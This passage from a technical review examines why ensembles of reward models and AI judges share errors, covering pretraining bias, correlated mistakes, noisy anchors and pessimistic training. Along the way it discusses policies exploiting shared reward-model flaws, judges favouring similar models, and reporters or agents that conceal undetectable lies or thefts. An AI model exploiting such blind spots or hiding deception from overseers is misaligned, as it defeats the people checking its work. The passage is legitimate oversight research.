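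Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias at its source by continuing training on added pairs in which the exaggerated version was always the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. This method works only for features that someone has already noticed.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Members can also share a bias that comes from pretraining rather than from the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score every entry in their vocabularies as the answer.

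In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The new study found a similar pattern across 54 versions of the prompts. Gemma-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

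The difference already appeared in the probabilities the pretrained models gave these words. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. One-word answers are an unusual test, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is an error. But the result means five reward models fine-tuned from Llama can agree on a preference that the labellers never expressed.

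Adding a Gemma-based member would turn that preference into disagreement, which an aggregation rule can detect, but it wouldn't expose a tendency that both families share. Even Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles had limited variety, since all their T5 models had the same design and were trained on different samples of the same web text.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

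Much more evidence exists about language models in general than about reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guess among wrong answers |
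|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some similarities had an obvious cause, such as one model being an extension of another, but others didn't. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, despite having no publicly stated connection.

When two models both got a question wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. This rate also rose with accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the rate would be about 74%.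 On the Hugging Face data the rise was smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

Part of this rise could come from the questions. Accurate models may rule out the absurd options and then choose the same plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy and takes account of each model's confidence. It is

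κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models were equally good but otherwise unrelated. κ is zero when the models agree no more than chance and one when they agree completely. Suppose each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.6, and every question has four options. Chance agreement is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4/3 = 0.41. If observed agreement is 0.60, κ is 0.32.

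Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both sets of questions, similarity (κ) rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that errors became more alike as models improved, but they relied on multiple-choice questions and mostly on models from 2024 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and measured how much a whole panel loses.

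### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli had nine models from seven families act as judges on four tests. Three tests asked how two pieces of text were related, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The fourth used comparisons from RewardBench. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and calculated the effective number of members, here called effective votes.

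| Test | Effective votes | Panel's majority, % correct | Best single judge, % correct | Predicted for independent judges, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, where the average correlation was 0.39, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Using judges from different companies helped very little. Correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

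Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes. Seven judges with the panel's average correlation would have been worth 2.09, so the best judges' errors were more alike than average. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation to 0.46.

Weighting the judges' votes didn't help much. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 percentage points. Weights based on the correlations between the judges' errors closed about a fifth of the gap to independent judges on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

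The three text tests deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. RewardBench, which is closest to a reward model's work and has clearer answers, gave the lowest figure.

### When 67 models fail together

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to measure how often every model in a pool gives a wrong answer. On one mathematics test, joint failures were more common than expected from the correlations between models. There was no discrepancy for pools of two models, but it grew as the pools got larger.

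The format of the questions made a large difference:

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0 to 8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3 to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6 to 17.6% |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | up to 3% |

Chen then removed the options from the science questions and asked the models to write their own answers. Every model failed the same ten of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%), whereas in multiple-choice form at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide joint failures that matter for written answers, which are what most reward models score.

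These percentages are based on few events, and a handful of mistakes in an answer key would look like joint failures. A panel of five language models graded the written science answers, and these judges could have shared errors of their own.

Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

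### From fixed questions to optimised answers

Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues and Chen mostly measured errors that models make when they answer questions, whereas a reward model judges answers that a policy has written. If no reward model in an ensemble can solve a problem, the members may still recognise a correct solution, or they may all underrate it. It is more dangerous when they all overrate a bad answer. Kim and colleagues' measure comes closest to this case, because if many models would choose the same wrong answer themselves, many of them may also accept it.

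The questions in fixed tests are also chosen without regard to the panel's weaknesses, while optimisation favours answers that exploit them, so a panel's error rate on ordinary items can't be used to estimate its error rate after policy training. A low effective number of votes also doesn't prove that a policy will find a serious exploit, since the shared errors might concern subtle distinctions that don't affect its answers. Eisenstein and colleagues could identify the lists and the doubled summaries only after training the policies.

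Correlation between the policy's errors and the reward models' errors also matters. Kim and colleagues used one model at a time as a judge, treating its HELM answers as the answer key for grading the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was larger for models from the judge's own company.

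Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves, when nine judges graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. After correcting for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Developers often build the policy and the reward models from the same family, so every member may score some of the policy's mistakes as correct before optimisation begins.

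## Checking an ensemble against evidence from outside it

A shared error can't be detected from the members' scores alone. Finding one requires either an assumption about how the errors arise or an anchor, which is a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or an exact check of a mathematical answer. Human labels are the most direct anchor, but they are expensive. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person over four years of full-time work.

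### Labelling what the members disagree about

With so few labels to spend, it seems sensible to spend them on comparisons that divide the ensemble. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each member started as a copy of one 417-million-parameter language model with a new random output layer, and trained on its own random half of the labelled comparisons. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and requested the human label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. The researchers tried four ways of choosing that one:

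- at random
- the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%
- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most
- the comparison that one randomly picked member scored highest (Thompson sampling)

Over five training runs, none of the last three selection methods produced a significantly more accurate ensemble than choosing comparisons at random. Picking comparisons with predictions near 50% wastes labels on those that divide people. Picking them by the variance between members' predictions should avoid this, so Gleave and Irving checked whether that variance tracked the ensemble's errors.

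Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and used it to label comparisons for new ensembles, so they knew the exact probability behind every label. The rank correlation between the members' variance and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The higher figure explains about 13% of the variation in error. They suggest pretraining several models so that the members differ more. They studied only summaries and chose from existing pairs, so a method that wrote new pairs for people to compare might gain more.

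No one seems to have published a test of disagreement-based labelling with separately pretrained reward models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still places several small reward networks on one frozen language model. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which trains models to score each step of a solution, gives each ensemble member a different random output layer and adds a penalty that keeps the layer near its starting values. This preserves some variety in the output layers but can't supply a feature that the underlying model lacks.

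Other recent tests of active labelling, in which an algorithm chooses what to label, have had mixed results. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) chose comparisons by disagreement on 12 simulated control tasks. When a program generated the labels from the true reward, the active version of its method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks. With labels from crowd workers, no method's active version beat its random version, possibly because the workers wanted different things. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used AI judges as labellers and selected by the policy's uncertainty and the gap between two answers' rewards, without an ensemble. They found negligible gains in win rate, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. With one of the judges, however, active selection protected their most fragile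 model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random selection and none under active selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a method that consistently beat its baselines at predicting human choices between dialogue answers, averaged over 50 runs.

Labelling the answers that the members disagree about is poorly suited to finding shared errors, even if it beats random choice in other ways, because the members agree about those errors. Suppose every member badly overrates the same one in 200 answers. A random sample of 600 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while labelling only disputed answers may miss them all. The answers that best-of-n selects are a better place to look, because it tends to select overrated answers.

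The labels also have to come from outside the ensemble. In a pilot by Afrin and Shihab, one group of policies trained on prompts with high ensemble disagreement and another on random prompts, but the answers in both groups were labelled using the ensemble's own mean score, so any error the models shared went into the training data. Over three pairs of training runs, a separate judge scored the high-disagreement group 0.023 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero.

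### Why one noisy anchor looks like a shared error

Labellers and held-out judges make mistakes of their own. Suppose an anchor gives an answer the value q + η, where q is its true quality and η is the anchor's error. A developer who uses this value to estimate member i's error gets

sᵢ − (q + η) = eᵢ − η

The same η appears in every member's estimated error. If it is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to each member's error variance and to the covariance of every pair. The members' disagreement doesn't change, because η cancels when one member's estimated error is subtracted from another's. A noisy anchor therefore has the same effect on the measurements as a shared error.

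The distortion can be large. Suppose five members have independent errors of variance 1, and the anchor's error also has variance 1. Each member's measured error variance is then 2 and each covariance is 1, so the members appear to have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number of members gives 1.67 instead of 5.

A second anchor can remove the distortion. Let ē be the error of the ensemble's mean score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two anchors. The developer estimates ē once with each anchor and multiplies the two estimates. On average, the product is

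average of (ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = Var(ē) − average of ēη₁ − average of ēη₂ + average of η₁η₂

If all three errors average zero and are independent, the last three terms vanish and the variance of ē remains. Afrin and Shihab checked this with 200,000 simulated errors from a four-member ensemble whose true value for Var(ē) was 0.625:

| Variance of each anchor's error | Estimate from one anchor | Estimate from two anchors |
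|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

An exact check doesn't need this correction because its error is zero. For any other check, the weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. If the two anchors share an error with each other but not with the ensemble, the last term stays positive and the ensemble looks worse than it is. If they share the ensemble's error, it looks better than it is. In the earlier example of an ensemble with mostly shared error, the mean's error variance was 4.02, including 4 from the shared error. If both anchors had that same shared error, it would cancel completely and the estimated variance would be 0.02.

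Anchors from different model families aren't necessarily independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, on eight answers per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on GSM8K word problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were true quality plus an unrelated error, the correlation could be negative only because of sampling noise. So these two models didn't behave like noisy measurements of the same thing on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a substitute for an exact check.

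The choice of anchor also changed the ensemble's estimated loss of quality compared with picking the best of the eight answers. The estimate was 3.8 with one anchor and 6.1 with the other on GSM8K, and 4.0 and 7.3 on open-ended prompts. On GSM8K's word problems, an exact check could show which model was better. When at least one of the eight answers was correct, the Llama-based model ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time, and the Mistral-based model did so 66% of the time. Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a held-out judge.

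### Turning the measurement into a guarantee

Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a certificate, meaning a limit on how far best-of-n can overstate quality that holds with a stated probability. The procedure takes two random answers to each of m prompts. For each anchor, it computes the combined score minus the anchor's value for both answers, and subtracts one result from the other to get a difference Δ. The subtraction removes any constant that applies to the whole prompt. Half the average of Δ₁Δ₂ is then an estimate v̂ of the error variance. To allow for chance, the procedure adds a margin:

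upper limit on the variance = v̂ + C₁C₂ √[log(1/δ) / (2m)]

C₁ and C₂ are the maximum sizes of the two differences, and δ is the accepted probability that the true variance exceeds the limit. A standard inequality for bounded errors converts this variance into a limit on the error of the selected answer.

On GSM8K, Afrin and Shihab used the exact answer check as one anchor and a Llama-based reward model as the other. With 80 pairs, C₁ = C₂ = 2 and δ = 0.025, the margin is 0.61, about 36 times the median estimate v̂ of 0.017. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, aggregation rule and n, the certificate added nothing to what the range of the scores already implied. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

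More pairs alone wouldn't make the certificate useful for best-of-32. Even if a developer knew that the variance was exactly 0.017, about 0.4% of answers could still have the maximum error of 2. A set of 32 answers would then contain such an error about 13% of the time, far more often than the 2.5% that the certificate allows. A useful guarantee would need tighter limits on error size or direct evidence about the most extreme errors.

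### Modelling the hidden causes

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared errors without an anchor. They had 11 to 20 small language models rate the same answers. They assume that the ratings depend on true quality, a few hidden influences such as length, and direct links between some of the models.

The simpler of its two versions starts with the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and inverts it. For normally distributed scores, a zero in the inverse means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other scores are known. The method then splits the inverse into two parts:

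inverse of the covariance matrix = S − L

S is mostly zeros and represents the direct links. L consists of a few patterns of weights across the judges, one for each hidden cause. The method assumes the strongest pattern reflects quality and uses its weights to combine the scores. This works only if the hidden causes are independent of one another and differ in strength, their patterns are at right angles, and quality causes more of the shared variation than anything else.

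The other version treats quality and the hidden influence as yes-or-no properties, so an answer can be good or bad and, for example, long or short. It sorts the judges into three groups, which must be independent of one another once quality and the hidden influence are fixed. It then multiplies scores from all three groups and averages the products over the answers. These three-way averages contain information that pairwise covariances lack, and they can determine the judges' typical scores for each of the four kinds of answer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular answer is good.

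On six sets of numerical ratings, the simpler version had the lowest error of the methods tested. Its error was 5% to 33% lower than the plain average's, depending on the dataset, and up to 26.8% lower than majority voting's. On six classification and preference datasets, the three-group version beat the plain average every time, while the simpler version did worse than the plain average on three. The method also resisted some tricks that fool AI judges. Majority voting accepted 67% of wrong answers that used the phrase "Thought process:", while the three-group version accepted none. With the word "Solution", the three-group version still accepted 37%, compared with 56% for majority voting.

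The assumption about right angles rules out the kind of shared error that matters most for an ensemble. If every member's score is q + c + uᵢ, quality and the shared error affect all the members equally, so their patterns of weights are identical. Either version of CARE would find a single cause, q + c, and label it quality. CARE can remove a bias towards length only if some judges are more biased than others, relative to how strongly they respond to quality. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests was a favourable case. They added a program that scored answers by length alone, and CARE gave it a weight of 0.74 in a separate length pattern and only 0.10 in the quality pattern. One small Gemma model also had a high length weight, 0.60, but most of the other judges had almost none.

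In a simulation where a hidden influence caused most of the variation the judges shared, the simpler version was no more accurate than random guessing. The three-group version remained accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct groups and used labelled examples to identify which component was quality. The main experiments also relied on labels, because Zhao and colleagues chose the method's settings by its performance on a labelled 15% of the data. They also suggest using a small set of human ratings to decide which pattern represents quality. That seems a good use of scarce labels, since picking one of two or three patterns takes far less evidence than estimating every judge's errors.

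### Training against the least favourable model

An ensemble's members are only a few of the many models that fit the training data about equally well. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen proposes searching through all of these for the one least favourable to the agent. A second learner, which Cohen calls the Adversary, fits a world model to the observations and rewards the agent collects as it acts. This model is trained to predict low rewards for the agent, but its loss may be only slightly higher than the best model's. The agent then trains inside it. Allowing a higher loss makes the agent more pessimistic.

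With reward models, a developer could train the policy to maximise

the lowest value of [average score of the policy's answers − average score of reference answers]

over all reward models whose loss on the human comparisons is within ε of the lowest possible loss. The reference answers are necessary because the Adversary could otherwise subtract a huge constant from every score without changing its fit. AdvPO, the method that looked for the worst plausible weights in a reward model's final layer, is a limited version of this search.

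If even one model in the set is accurate, a policy's true value is at least the lowest value predicted by any model in the set, because the lowest prediction can't be higher than the accurate one. The minimum rule relies on the same reasoning, but it covers only the few models that a developer trained.

Cohen's main example is lying. Suppose the training data contain many lies, all of which people punished. One model that fits these data predicts punishment for every lie, and another predicts punishment only for lies that people can detect. The second may be more probable, but the Adversary can use the first, so lying always looks bad to the agent during training. The agent practises inside the Adversary's model, so it can also try subtle lies that no person has encountered, and it is punished for those too.

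Cohen applies the same argument to a puzzle that Christiano, Cotra and Xu published in 2021. People watch videos of a vault and label whether a diamond is still inside, and developers train a reporter on these labels to answer the same question from an AI system's internal information. One reporter that fits the labels gives the system's best information about the diamond. Another predicts what a person watching the video would say, so it misses a theft that doesn't show on the video. Cohen would keep many reporters and raise the alarm if any of them reports a theft, instead of trying to make training produce the right one.

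### What pessimism costs

For any action, some model that fits the data may predict disaster. Cohen's example is a model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If the Adversary can find a plausible objection to every action, the agent can't act.

Cohen replies in part by adding data showing that certain actions turned out well, which the Adversary's model then has to fit. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) developed this idea for an idealised agent with a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across these models. If three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the agent keeps two of them when β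 = 0.95 and all three when β = 0.98.

Before each action, the agent also samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by at least a randomly chosen margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also proved that, with suitable settings, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Their agent would generally need an impractical amount of computation, and they cite earlier experiments in which always assuming the worst case did more harm than good.

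Cohen also suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions. An agent trained on examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying, and use ordinary averages for everything else, including ferries. Developers can also penalise complicated models more heavily, which prevents the Adversary from using the stranger objections. If an agent is still too cautious to be useful, Cohen considers that a much better failure than a catastrophe.

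These measures reduce the drawbacks of pessimism but also weaken its protection. A mentor's data provides evidence only for actions like the mentor's, so an excellent answer in a new style may still score badly. Selective pessimism requires developers to know in advance which problems to guard against. They could name lying, but nobody had named list formatting as a problem before the policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues began to overuse it.

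### Is a truthful model in the set?

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and they measure value by the rewards the agent receives, so an answer that fools the person giving the reward counts as a success. The argument about the vault also depends on correct labels. If thieves fooled the labellers in some of the training videos, the reporter that predicts people's answers fits the labels better than the accurate reporter, which may then drop out of the set.

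The same can happen with reward models. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, labellers pick the longer one 73% of the time. A biased reward model that predicts this has an average loss of 0.58 on such pairs, while a truthful one predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.69. If a tenth of all comparisons are like this, the truthful model's overall loss is about 0.011 higher. The set includes the truthful model only if ε is at least that large, and the developer cannot work out this number from the comparisons.

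Selecting models by their probability, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, would penalise the truthful model much more heavily. With 50,000 comparisons, 5,000 of them of this kind, the biased model assigns the data a probability about e⁵⁵⁰ times higher than the truthful model does. No practical value of β would keep the truthful model in the set.

Raising ε readmits the truthful model, but it also admits false ones. If labellers preferred accurate answers as often and as strongly as they favoured longer ones, the two preferences would leave the same pattern in the data. An ε large enough to admit a model that ignores length would therefore also admit one that ignores accuracy, and the Adversary would use whichever lowered the policy's score more. To distinguish the length bias from a real preference, developers need comparisons that are free of the bias, for example from labellers who have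 time to check whether the longer answer is better. With enough of these in the training data, the truthful model fits at least as well as the biased one, so a small ε would include it.
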